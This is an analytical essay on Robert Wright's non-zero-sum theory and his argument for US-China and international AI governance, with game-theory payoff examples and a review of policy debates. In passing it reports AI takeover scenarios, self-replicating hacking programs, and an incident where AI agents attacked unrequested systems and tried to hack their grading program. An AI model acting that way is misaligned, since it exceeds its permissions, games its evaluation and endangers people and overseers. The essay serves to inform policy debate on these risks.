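# Robert Wright's Non-Zero-Sum Argument and the International Governance of AI

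## The argument of Nonzero

Robert Wright is an American journalist who writes about evolution, religion and foreign policy. In his third book, *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* (2000), he argues that new technologies keep putting people into situations where they will gain together or lose together, and that societies have grown larger and more tightly connected as people found ways to gain. *Politics, human nature, and tips on averting the apocalypse*, the statement of purpose for his NonZero Newsletter, lists climate change, pandemics and arms races in nuclear weapons and AI among the situations of this kind that nations now face. In *The God Test* (2026), Wright makes AI the main case.

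Wright was born in Oklahoma in 1957, grew up a Southern Baptist and studied public and international affairs at Princeton. He has no doctorate, and he told Dike Blair, in *Interview with Robert Wright*, that "synthesizer" suits him better than "theorist." That seems fair, since *Nonzero* takes its game theory from mathematicians of the 1940s, its picture of societies growing more complex by stages from nineteenth-century anthropology, and much of its economics from Adam Smith. Wright's own contribution is the claim that one mechanism runs through all of it. Satin (2005) reported in *Robert Wright's gloom-defying book Nonzero* that Bill Clinton called the book "astonishing" and urged White House staff to read it.

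### Games that people win or lose together

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the book's introduction, which a website republished as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), Wright starts from the distinction that the field's founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, drew between zero-sum and non-zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, such as Wright's example of tennis, one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, the sides can gain together or lose together, depending on how they act. His extreme case is the crew of Apollo 13, the American spacecraft that broke down on its way to the moon in 1970. Either all three astronauts would get home or none would, so none of them could gain at another's expense.

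Most relationships have both zero-sum and non-zero-sum elements. In an interview excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Zerosum vs. Non-Zerosum Games*, Wright gave the example of doubles tennis, where partners win or lose every point together but their relationship with the opposing pair is zero-sum. Similarly, a merchant and a customer both want a sale but disagree about the price.

Wright uses "non-zero-sum" to cover lose-lose outcomes as much as win-win ones, although an early review, Publishers Weekly's *Nonzero the Logic of Human Destiny* (2000), treated the term as a synonym for "win-win." In *Progress is not a zero-sum game*, Wright (2006) told a TED audience that a non-zero-sum game guarantees only that the players' fortunes "will be correlated for better or worse." An outcome is positive sum when the gains exceed the losses, and Pinker (2011), in *Positive-Sum Games*, points out that other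 choices in the same game can produce a net loss. Wright coined "non-zero-sumness" for the amount that two parties stand to gain or lose jointly before either has acted. The United States and Russia have a great deal of it because each can destroy the other.

A shared interest does not ensure that anyone will act on it. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked out in 1950 at the Rand Corporation. Rand was funding game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later added the story, in which police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet, or defect by testifying against the other. They both serve short sentences if both keep quiet and long ones if both testify. If only one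 testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves the longest sentence.

Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does. If the other keeps quiet, testifying brings freedom instead of a short sentence. If the other testifies, testifying avoids the longest sentence. So both testify, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. Game theorists call this result an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual silence would be better for both suspects, but it is not an equilibrium, because either one could go free by testifying.

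In Wright's account, two barriers keep people from gains they could share, which Satin summarizes as blocked information and blocked trust. If the suspects in a prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other and punish a broken promise, they would be playing a different game with a better equilibrium. Much of what Wright calls social structure (leaders, contracts, courts, treaties) helps people communicate or enforce promises in this way. But as Francis Fukuyama objected in *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, his review in The Wilson Quarterly, game theory does not guarantee that people will find the best arrangement.

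### The mechanism, and a case from the book

Wright summarizes his theory as history's "core pattern." First, a new technology lets people cooperate in new ways, with more people or across greater distances, which creates a chance of joint gain. Social structures then evolve that turn this chance into actual gain, such as a division of labor, a chief or a market. People come to depend on one another more, and the next technology reaches a larger, more connected society. In *The Storm Before the Calm*, Wright dates the start of this pattern to at least 15,000 years ago. He grants that the powerful have often exploited the weak, but he thinks mutual benefit has outweighed parasitism over the long run.

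The book's early chapters test the pattern on two groups of Native American hunter-gatherers. The Shoshone lived in the Great Basin, a desert region of the western United States that could support only a thin population. They hunted rabbits with a large net that a single family could not easily work. *A Cosmic History of Globalization* (de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons, 2001), a summary of a talk by Wright, reports that the hunt required a division of labor and someone in charge, the "rabbit boss." The hunt shows every step of the pattern on a small scale: a tool, a catch that people could make only jointly, some organization to make it, and families who now needed each other for part of their food. Shoshone social organization did not go much further than this, and for most purposes the family remained the largest unit.

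The peoples of the Northwest Coast went much further. In the chapter *The Invisible Brain*, Wright (2001) describes their massive salmon traps, and the smokehouses and cellars that stored fish for the winter. A leader known as the Big Man guided the building and use of the traps. People specialized, so one might weave blankets while a neighbor carved wood, and a single ceremonial robe could combine cedar bark from the south with copper from the north. The weaver relied on other people for food and on distant strangers for materials. People had come to depend so heavily on the traps and the Big Man's direction that, Wright says, the population would have had to shrink without them.

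Wright rejects the obvious explanation, that the coast was rich and the desert poor. The coast had more food per acre, but it also had more people to feed, and the traps and smokehouses that made fishing so productive also need explaining. People also don't automatically turn spare time into wealth. Wright cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who calculated in 1960 that the Kuikuru of the Amazon could have doubled or tripled their crop of manioc, a starchy root, and found that they preferred leisure. Manioc production soared when Europeans arrived with goods to trade, because the Kuikuru finally had someone nearby worth producing for.

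Wright's answer is population density. Adam Smith had observed that a division of labor depends on easy transport and communication, and before good boats or writing, the main way to get both was to live close to other people. A dense population is also better at inventing, since only one person has to think of a thing for everyone to copy it. Wright calls such a population an "invisible brain," with people as its neurons. More people produce more technology, which in turn feeds more people, so the process speeds up. By Wright's figures, innovations appeared roughly once every 20,000 years in the Middle Paleolithic, once every 1,400 years starting about 40,000 years ago, and once every 200 years after 10,000 BC.

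Wright acknowledges that those figures cannot show whether population drove invention or the reverse, and he thinks each drove the other. He has somewhat better evidence from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut the Americas off from the Old World and Tasmania off from Australia. Following the economist Michael Kremer, he notes that the smaller population fell behind technologically in both cases. Explorers found that the Tasmanians lacked the bone needles and boomerangs that Australians had. Because the sea separated these populations, the comparison is more persuasive than a simple correlation, although it covers only four landmasses.

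This evidence is also about tools, so for his further claim that bigger populations acquire bigger and more elaborate governments, Wright relies on comparisons between societies. In Polynesia, for example, the islands with larger and denser populations had more complex polities. He treats such societies as "living fossils" that preserve the stages others passed through. This assumption is contested. The Shoshone and the Northwest Coast peoples, for instance, lived at the same time, and neither society developed into the other.

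### Rivals outside, cooperation inside

Wright raises a difficulty with this account at the end of the same chapter. Joining a larger group usually means obeying someone, which families, like individuals, would rather not do. He doubts that the prospect of more fish is always enough to make them give up their independence.

War and the threat of war account for much of the remaining growth in cooperation. Two villages that fear a third share an interest in defense, because a raid that destroys one leaves the other exposed. Their largely zero-sum conflict with the enemy makes their relationship with each other more non-zero-sum. Smith (2019), in *Robert Wright's Nonzero and the growth of cooperative complexity*, quotes the book's formula: "competition between entities encourages integration within them." In an interview excerpted by P2P Foundation, Wright said that competition with other societies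 was one of the main reasons societies became more elaborately cooperative over the last eight or ten thousand years. Villages combined into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms into states, partly because those that failed to combine were vulnerable to those that did.

This creates a problem for any forecast about the whole planet, since, as Wright put it in the same interview, there is no other planet to fight. One of the forces that carried people from the village to the nation-state is missing at the last step. He replies that war between countries with nuclear weapons and entangled economies is becoming a game that both sides lose, so avoiding it is a shared interest of the kind that an enemy used to create. The reply is partly convincing, but a common danger does not unite countries quite as an invader does. Each country can hope that the others will make the sacrifices needed to deal with it,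 and the temptation to leave it to them has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma.

### Governing the planet

The dangers that Wright described in 2000 in *The Storm Before the Calm* include currency markets shaken by electronic speculation, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of rogue regimes and cults, countries splitting along ethnic and religious lines, a plague that air travelers might carry around the world, and storms that global warming may have made worse. Several of these have the same source as the gains, since the jets that carry trade also carry microbes. Wright (2003), in *Two Years Later, a Thousand Years Ago*, an essay for *The New York Times*, gives older examples, including the bubonic plague, which moved from city to city along medieval trade routes.

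Wright argues that in the past, government tended to expand until it covered the area over which people traded and could hurt each other. If that area is now the world, some form of government should follow. Satin quotes a line from the book: "World governance, you might say, is human destiny." Wright does not mean a single world state. In passages that Smith discusses, he describes tax policy, accounting standards, environmental policy and policing gradually moving above the national level. The result could resemble the European Union, whose members keep their governments but give up some of their sovereignty. The 2003 essay offers the Hanseatic League as a precedent. Merchants in German cities formed it in the late Middle Ages to fight off pirates, and no state governed it.

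In a February 2001 talk that de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons summarize, Wright said that a workable climate agreement would require states to surrender some sovereignty and hold each other to their commitments. He took the World Trade Organization and the European Union as signs that states can do this. In 2003 he applied the same reasoning to weapons. Each country would accept international inspectors on its own soil in exchange for knowing that they visit every other country too. Inspections would give countries the information about each other that the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma lack.

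Wright describes all this as a "test" toward which history has been moving the species. It is partly a test of political imagination, meaning a willingness to change the structures of government, and partly a test of what he calls moral imagination. The 2003 essay ties moral imagination closely to security. As technology makes it easier for small, angry groups to kill large numbers of people, the grievances of distant strangers become a practical concern for everyone else.

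### What Wright means by destiny

The book's subtitle refers to a "logic of human destiny," but Wright qualifies the word "destiny" almost immediately. He predicts only broad features of political and economic life, which he considers extremely likely but does not call inevitable. He compares this kind of destiny to a poppy seed's, arguing in *The Storm Before the Calm* that it makes sense to say a poppy seed is destined to become a poppy, even though some seeds end up on bagels. His reasons are that a seed will very probably become a poppy in the right conditions, that the alternative for the seed is death, and that its DNA is a program for producing a flower.

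Wright also thinks that natural selection built genes into cells, cells into organisms and organisms into societies by the same non-zero-sum logic. He tentatively suggests that such a consistent direction may be a sign of some larger purpose. The case for international governance does not depend on either idea.

The second part matters more. Wright says that the only real alternatives to the future he outlines are extremely unpleasant, the worst being that "we could blow up the world." In passages from the end of the book, which appear alongside notes on his lecture *Technology and Interdependence* (2003), he writes that war and mass slaughter could end, or could conceivably destroy us. He told Blair that he had made the paperback edition more guarded before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that people who had not read the book tended to mistake him for an unqualified optimist. But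 this qualification makes it hard to say what course of events would count against the theory, since it predicts global institutions but also allows for civilization to collapse before they appear.

Wright leaves what he calls "wiggle room" between success and ruin. A stable world order could come with varying degrees of freedom and privacy, and it could come late. If countries put off cooperating, Wright wrote in 2003, a nuclear explosion or a large biological attack would eventually persuade even stubborn opponents of arms control. By then, he expected, hatred would run so deep that keeping people safe would require severe policing, with closer monitoring of everyday life and fewer civil liberties.

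## Wright's case that AI needs international governance

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Wright wrote that AI was already "a textbook case" for global governance, meaning rules and bodies that coordinate states, with or without a world government. His argument in the newsletter post *The world's very big AI test* (2023) starts from two properties of AI. First, harm that begins in one country can spread to others. Wright's example is a set of hacking bots that improve as they move from computer to computer and could, in the extreme case, take down the internet. Second, each country has a reason to leave its own AI unrestrained while others do, since it could otherwise fall behind economically or militarily.

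In economic terms, spillover is a negative externality, meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision. It puts countries in something like a prisoner's dilemma, so Wright concludes that restraint will usually require a binding agreement.

A country may be able to do little on its own to protect itself from AI. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of releasing an AI that damages all ten. Every country then faces a risk of just under 10 percent a year. If one country regulates well enough to eliminate its own contribution, its risk only falls to a little under 9 percent, and the other nine get the same benefit without regulating. But if most of the danger comes from one or two countries, strict rules there would protect everyone.

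In a 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Wright gave two main examples of AI dangers that cross borders (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). AI could help someone build a bioweapon and start a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. Or a self-replicating hacking program could spread between data centers, taking over computing power and getting stronger as it went. A country could feel secure against either only if it knew that nobody abroad was building certain kinds of AI.

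Some of the harms that worry Wright don't cross borders in this way. *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI, First Prevent Cold War II*, his June 2023 essay for The Washington Post, also lists waves of unemployment, new tools for stoking partisan conflict, and "mind hackers" who draw vulnerable people into dark worlds. A government can do much about unemployment on its own. Wright also told Rozenshtein that a bioweapon or a runaway hacking program was less likely than disruption to jobs. His case for international governance therefore depends mostly on the less likely dangers, which are also far more destructive. That is a reasonable basis for policy, as it is for nuclear arms control, but someone who thinks these dangers are very remote will find the case much weaker.

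Wright would start with the United States and China. In *The coming US-China rapprochement*, a newsletter post from July 2026, he calls China "the other AI superpower" and the logical place for America to begin, but he doesn't explain why. The made-up example suggests one reason, since an agreement between the countries with the most dangerous systems would remove most of the risk. China has also begun with a larger group, founding a World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that neither the United States nor China was ready to slow down, but that they had plenty to talk about.

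### From the 2023 essay to a national pause

In the Washington Post essay, Wright asked whether AI, rather than a second cold war, should be the organizing principle of American foreign policy. In the version on his own site, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), he compared the change he wanted to the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, but this time he wanted the United States to engage its adversary. He thought regulating AI would require intrusive monitoring and rules that countries revise as the technology changes, and that both would be much harder in a cold war. He also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who hoped the two countries would see that "we're all in the same boat" and cited American and Soviet arms control as a precedent.

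*The God Test* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by taking a much longer view of history. Wright describes the arrival of AI as a major threshold in the history of the planet, and says that getting through it safely will take "a big reorientation of human thought" as well as new laws. In April 2023 he stressed that the case for international regulation did not depend on exotic scenarios, but he has since become more worried about AI acting on its own. Rozenshtein pointed out that the book spends more time on rogue AI than on people misusing AI. Wright agreed, explaining that readers need more persuading about rogue AI. This emphasis may lead readers who find an AI takeover far-fetched to discount the dangers of bioweapons and hacking too.

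By July 2026, US policy had moved closer to Wright's position. The Trump administration had kept two powerful models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, off the market while it assessed their dangers. It had also opened a formal dialogue with China on AI safety after a summit in Beijing. Wright understood the dialogue to be narrowly focused on cybersecurity at that point. He expected it to broaden as AI advanced if the two governments could keep it going, which he called "a big if."

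Wright was most struck that Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, had started talking about a treaty. Harris's argument is narrower than Wright's. He is certain that China will get around the safeguards on the most capable American models and use the models for hacking, so he thinks the US government is right to hold them back. But if the government does so routinely, he argues, American AI will slow down and China may race ahead. The United States can prevent that with a treaty that it can verify and enforce, or by disrupting China's ability to build AI, which Harris calls "sub-threshold warfare." Wright doubts that the second option would stay below the threshold. Harris says that making a treaty verifiable would be "very hard."

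In November 2026 Wright went further with a post titled *It's Time to Start Governing AI*, which calls for a national AI pause. This is compatible with the 2023 argument, though slightly in tension with its claim that a country that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage. A pause in a country that builds many of the most dangerous systems would lower the risk for everyone while it lasted. How long it could last would depend partly on what other countries did in the meantime, which is why Harris wants a treaty.

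### The easy way or the hard way

*The God Test* also predicts that humanity will end up with a "global brain" one way or another. People can build it gradually and cooperatively, which Wright calls "the easy way," or assemble it in a hurry amid crisis and chaos, which he calls "the hard way." The question, he writes, is "whether you build yourself a home or stumble your way into a prison." Nathan Labenz read the passage aloud when he interviewed Wright for *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

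For the political side of this, Wright borrows the term "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, meaning a single decision-making order at the highest level in the world. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a government run by AI, and it could treat people well or badly. On a 2024 episode of his podcast, Wright discussed with Bostrom whether to welcome a singleton, and he told Labenz that they largely agree.

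Wright would like the singleton to be a global democracy, run by humans, with very decentralized power. The easy way is to move deliberately toward something like this, with only as much central power as people need to control the technology. The hard way includes a group using AI to stage a coup, and an AI seizing power for itself. Wright thinks the world will very likely reach global coordination in one of these ways.

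Wright is wary of central power because a global tyranny would have no competitors. A national dictatorship has foreign rivals that may outperform it or take in its refugees, but, as he told Rozenshtein, there is only one planet. He sees a smaller version of this dilemma in the United States, where he wants the national government to regulate AI but worries about giving the executive branch too much control over it.

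Wright gives less reason to think that a singleton of some kind must come. States could go on for a long time with several AI powers, a few narrow agreements and no order above them, even though the border-crossing argument explains why this would be dangerous. They have lived with nuclear weapons in roughly this way since the 1940s.

### Fukuyama's objection

Fukuyama made a similar point about *Nonzero* in The Wilson Quarterly. He had himself argued that history has a direction, and he accepted that over thousands of years people have found more and more ways to gain together. But he objected that most games have several equilibria. Even if we know that people will settle on a stable arrangement, we don't know which one, and it may be far from the best. A dictatorship and a constitutional democracy can both provide the public goods a society needs, but it matters enormously to people which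 one they live under.

The prisoner's dilemma, which Fukuyama uses as an illustration, has several equilibria only when the same players meet repeatedly, as governments do. If they care enough about the future, both cooperation and mistrust can be stable.

Societies can also stay in a bad equilibrium for centuries. Fukuyama cites economists who argue that China spent most of a millennium in a "low-level equilibrium trap," barely advancing beyond subsistence. A trend over thousands of years can include a standstill of many generations. He concludes that the theory "gives no support" to Wright's preferences for particular forms of global cooperation. He adds that planetary governance might come only after nuclear war, environmental collapse and devastating epidemics, and that it might then be "a giant police state."

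Wright concedes most of this in his account of the hard way. The prison in *The God Test* is very close to Fukuyama's police state, and people reach it through the same sort of crisis. Wright has also accepted that disasters often prompt people to redesign the international order. In an interview for Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*), he noted that *Star Trek*, with its federation of planets, first appeared about twenty years after the Second World War. He hoped it wouldn't take a true catastrophe this time.

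Wright bases his hope on events in the spring of 2026. He told Labenz that within about two months, the United States and China had begun official talks on AI safety, and President Trump, who had ridiculed a Biden administration order on AI, had issued a similar one on vetting powerful models. No catastrophe had forced either change. This is some evidence against Fukuyama's suggestion that only a disaster will bring about planetary governance, though talks and an executive order fall far short of it.

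The concession limits Wright's argument. If the long trend could end in either a home or a prison, a government can't use it to decide which one to build. Wright prefers decentralized, democratic arrangements because he values freedom and fears concentrated power, and these reasons would be equally good if history had no direction.

### What replaces the outside rival

In *Nonzero*, Wright hoped that the shared danger of war would unite humanity as outside enemies had once united villages and states. He now thinks AI might do this better. He told Labenz that people evolved to unite against attacks by hostile bands or packs of animals, and that technological threats have traditionally not felt much like such attacks. AI may feel more like one because it increasingly resembles another mind. Wright cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expects people to become more inclined to collaborate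 as they grasp how big AI is. Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* (2026) quotes a line from the book: "Shared trepidation can foster cooperation."

Reviewers disagreed about this. Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026) considered it one of the more hopeful parts of the book, since outside threats often end tribal fights. The New Republic's critic objected that more than 80 years of nuclear threat have made people "neither wiser nor more cooperative." That is too strong, because the United States and the Soviet Union reached arms control agreements while bitter adversaries. But those agreements were narrower than the "true global community" Wright is asking for.

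Another problem is that outside enemies not only frightened groups into cooperating but also conquered many that didn't. AI may cause similar fear, but no process eliminates planets that fail to cooperate and leaves the successful ones. AI is also an odd enemy, since governments want to use it against each other and many people like it. Wright says that AI need not be an enemy and that he can't predict its psychological effect.

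Wright has another answer that doesn't require an enemy. In a 2003 New York Times essay, he argued that economic interdependence makes people more tolerant, because they have a stake in getting along with those they trade with. He noted that ethnic and religious tolerance is most common in highly globalized countries such as the United States. This is only a correlation, and tolerant countries may find it easier to trade.

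### The argument without the theory of history

The border-crossing argument holds despite all of these objections to the theory, because it relies on claims about present-day technology and the incentives of present-day states. It would be just as strong if societies had been getting simpler for the last ten thousand years. Harris, for example, came to favor a treaty because he was worried about hacking. The theory does offer some encouragement, since it describes many occasions when people built the institutions they needed.

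The New Republic's critic shows that someone can reject Wright's picture of evolution and still be sympathetic to global governance. He calls that picture "mostly hokum," pointing out that bacteria, worms and crabs are still here and that many simple creatures evolved quite recently. Wright could reply that the most complex forms of life may have grown more complex even though simple ones survived. He told Labenz that multicellular life evolved several times independently, which suggests to him a strong tendency in that direction. This dispute has no bearing on whether a hacking program can cross a border.

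The same critic objects, more relevantly, that AI is a tool and that Wright exaggerates the danger by treating it as a possible god. This objection counts against the takeover scenarios but less against the rest of Wright's case, since even a tool would be dangerous if it helped someone make a pathogen.

Several reviewers wanted more detail about what to do. Publishers Weekly found the book "intriguing but unconvincing" and its solutions overly simplistic. Bayesian Investor called the advice underwhelming compared with Wright's talk of cosmic importance, and wished he had given a little detail on which AI policies to adopt. The book instead places much of its emphasis on a change of outlook, which Goldsmith, in an interview also titled *The God Test*, describes as "a modest moral upgrade across society." The complaint seems fair, because the border-crossing argument shows that countries need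 an agreement but includes little about its terms.

Scialabba (2026), reviewing the book for UnHerd, found it a little preachy and wanted more vividly imagined disasters, but thought Wright had shown that the case for some international governance of AI was a "no-brainer." He added that nuclear disarmament was a no-brainer 60 years ago, and that strict control of greenhouse gases has been one for 30 years.

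Rozenshtein pressed Wright on much the same point. He said that even the most extreme China hawks would agree that cooperating with China would be great if it were possible, but that they doubt any institutions could make cooperation last and keep one side from taking advantage of the other. Wright answered that he wanted such institutions to be as decentralized and democratic as the technology allowed, and that building them would be "a huge challenge."

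## Whether the AI race is a game both countries can win

Calling the AI race non-zero-sum doesn't show that either country should hold back. The prisoner's dilemma is non-zero-sum too, and each suspect still does better by testifying. Wright's case for restraint depends on how much the United States and China would gain or lose from each combination of choices, and his critics mostly disagree with him about those gains and losses.

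### A worked example

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose each country either restrains its AI development or races. If both restrain, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because neither pulls ahead and both have used resources trying. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

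If racing also endangers both countries, perhaps because a hacking program could escape and spread, then both countries' results fall by an expected loss, x, whenever at least one of them races. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 2 percent chance of losing 100 makes x equal to 2.

| | No shared loss | Shared loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
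| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

With a shared loss of 2, a country whose rival shows restraint gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If its rival races, it does better by racing, so each country wants to match the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, although each could catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both countries prefer restraint. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the shared loss, x, exceeds 1, the extra amount a country originally gained by racing while its rival showed restraint.

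In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on what a country expects its rival to do. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint brings 3p − x(1 − p) on average, and racing brings p(4 − x) + (1 − p)(1 − x). Restraint is at least as good as racing when p is 1/x or more. A country needs to be at least 50 percent confident that its rival will show restraint when x is 2, but only 25 percent confident when x is 4. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) likewise says that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

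The same technology can create both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In an example from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, building nuclear weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and getting them first lets it take 2 from its rival. Both countries build them and end up worse off. But once each can destroy the other in retaliation, deciding whether to use the weapons becomes a stag hunt, because each prefers peace if it expects the other to keep it. A commenter on the post adds a third game, Deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint, so neither would benefit from a treaty to restrain AI. This can happen when the risk of catastrophe is very low and a country would gain more by winning the race than it would lose by losing it.

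### What the formal models assume

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a paper for the Rand Corporation, starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Martin and Kelly (2026) are much more hopeful. They conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state.

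In the worked example, Martin and Kelly's conclusion would hold only if x were above 1 and each country were confident enough in the other's restraint. On confidence, Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that allow for verification and independent audits. But if the shared danger is small, even a country certain of its rival's restraint would gain by racing, unless the agreement punished it for doing so.

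Cooperation is also easier to sustain when the same governments meet repeatedly. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, models a repeated competition with no fixed end. But the prospect of later retaliation matters less if one breakthrough could permanently decide the AI race.

### Amodei's case for keeping a lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a prominent case for slowing down without giving up the American lead. Most of his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is about slowing down, and Amodei (2026) says two things convinced him it was necessary. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer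 systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This closely resembles Wright's example of hacking bots. The two men therefore agree that racing creates a serious danger for everyone, including countries that had no part in building the AI.

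Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. He thought even "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

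But Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows. He argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take risks with poorly controlled AI that American companies are working to prevent, and that even without an accident, those projects could "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Amodei's essay also asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and again supported coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

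Amodei could accept that the race is a stag hunt and still disagree with Wright about what to do, because the worse it is to fall behind, the more assurance a government should want before it restrains. In the worked example, a country that restrains while its rival races gets 0 before the shared loss. If being dominated by the rival makes this −3 instead, and x is 2, the confidence a country needs that its rival will also restrain rises from 50 percent to 80 percent.

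They may also disagree about whether a second racer adds to the danger. The example assumes the shared loss is the same whether one country races or both do. If the loss were 2 with one racer and 4 with two, a country would do better to restrain itself even if its rival raced, getting −2 instead of −3. This would support the national pause that Wright called for in November. Amodei's argument counts against such a pause, since he thinks careful companies add much less danger than careless ones and that well-built AI will be among the best defenses against badly built AI.

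Amodei has a stake in this dispute. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to want outside checks on Anthropic, although it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about China. Officials with no such stake have gone further than he has. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

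### How much time a lead can buy

A lead can serve as a safety buffer because the leading country can slow down for a while without falling behind. If the United States were eight months ahead, it could spend up to eight months on safety work before China caught up. It would not need China's permission or have to trust China to show restraint, but the time it spent would use up its lead.

The buffer provided by the American lead is enough only if safety work can be finished within it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown and that the lead is "nowhere near that long." An agreement with China is therefore probably necessary.

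Lifland also estimates what some of Amodei's proposals would achieve. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. In the group's modeling, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, but even if they are several times too low, the delays would still be much shorter than many years.

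Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. This fallback is fairly close to Amodei's position. They disagree mainly about whether safety needs a year or two or many more, and nobody has a reliable way to measure this yet.

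The buffer also has a political problem. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives some of it up. Officials who think the biggest risk is China getting ahead will be reluctant to do that, especially if they aren't sure how large the lead is.

### What China would do with a lead

The case for an American lead rests partly on a claim about China's aims that critics say supporters haven't shown to be true. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks what China would be leading in. An American model might solve the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more of its factories. Drones also need minerals, engineers, factories and trained military units, so a better model doesn't automatically produce a stronger army.

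*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs essay about Amodei's earlier writing, makes a different objection, arguing that authoritarianism describes how a country governs itself and does not make it a threat to others. Amodei himself had acknowledged that the Chinese people were the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. The essay also warns that his proposed "entente" of democracies could divide the world into two armed blocs, as the alliances before the First World War did.

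The objection is correct but incomplete. A government doesn't need proof that China intends to impose its system abroad to worry about a large Chinese military advantage, because intentions can change faster than armies can. But China can reason the same way about the United States. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window."

Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay fit this worry. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony." One policy observer, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei accepted that cooperation would eventually be necessary while openly trying to widen the American lead. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Much of this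 appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, so it is better evidence of what the Chinese government wants people to hear than of what its leaders privately fear.

### Sabotage and the chip controls

A country that feared permanent defeat might try to stop its rival before the race ended. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that if one country seemed close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, its rival might sabotage the project with cyberattacks or more aggressive measures. They hope this threat will deter countries from trying to dominate. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the mutually assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

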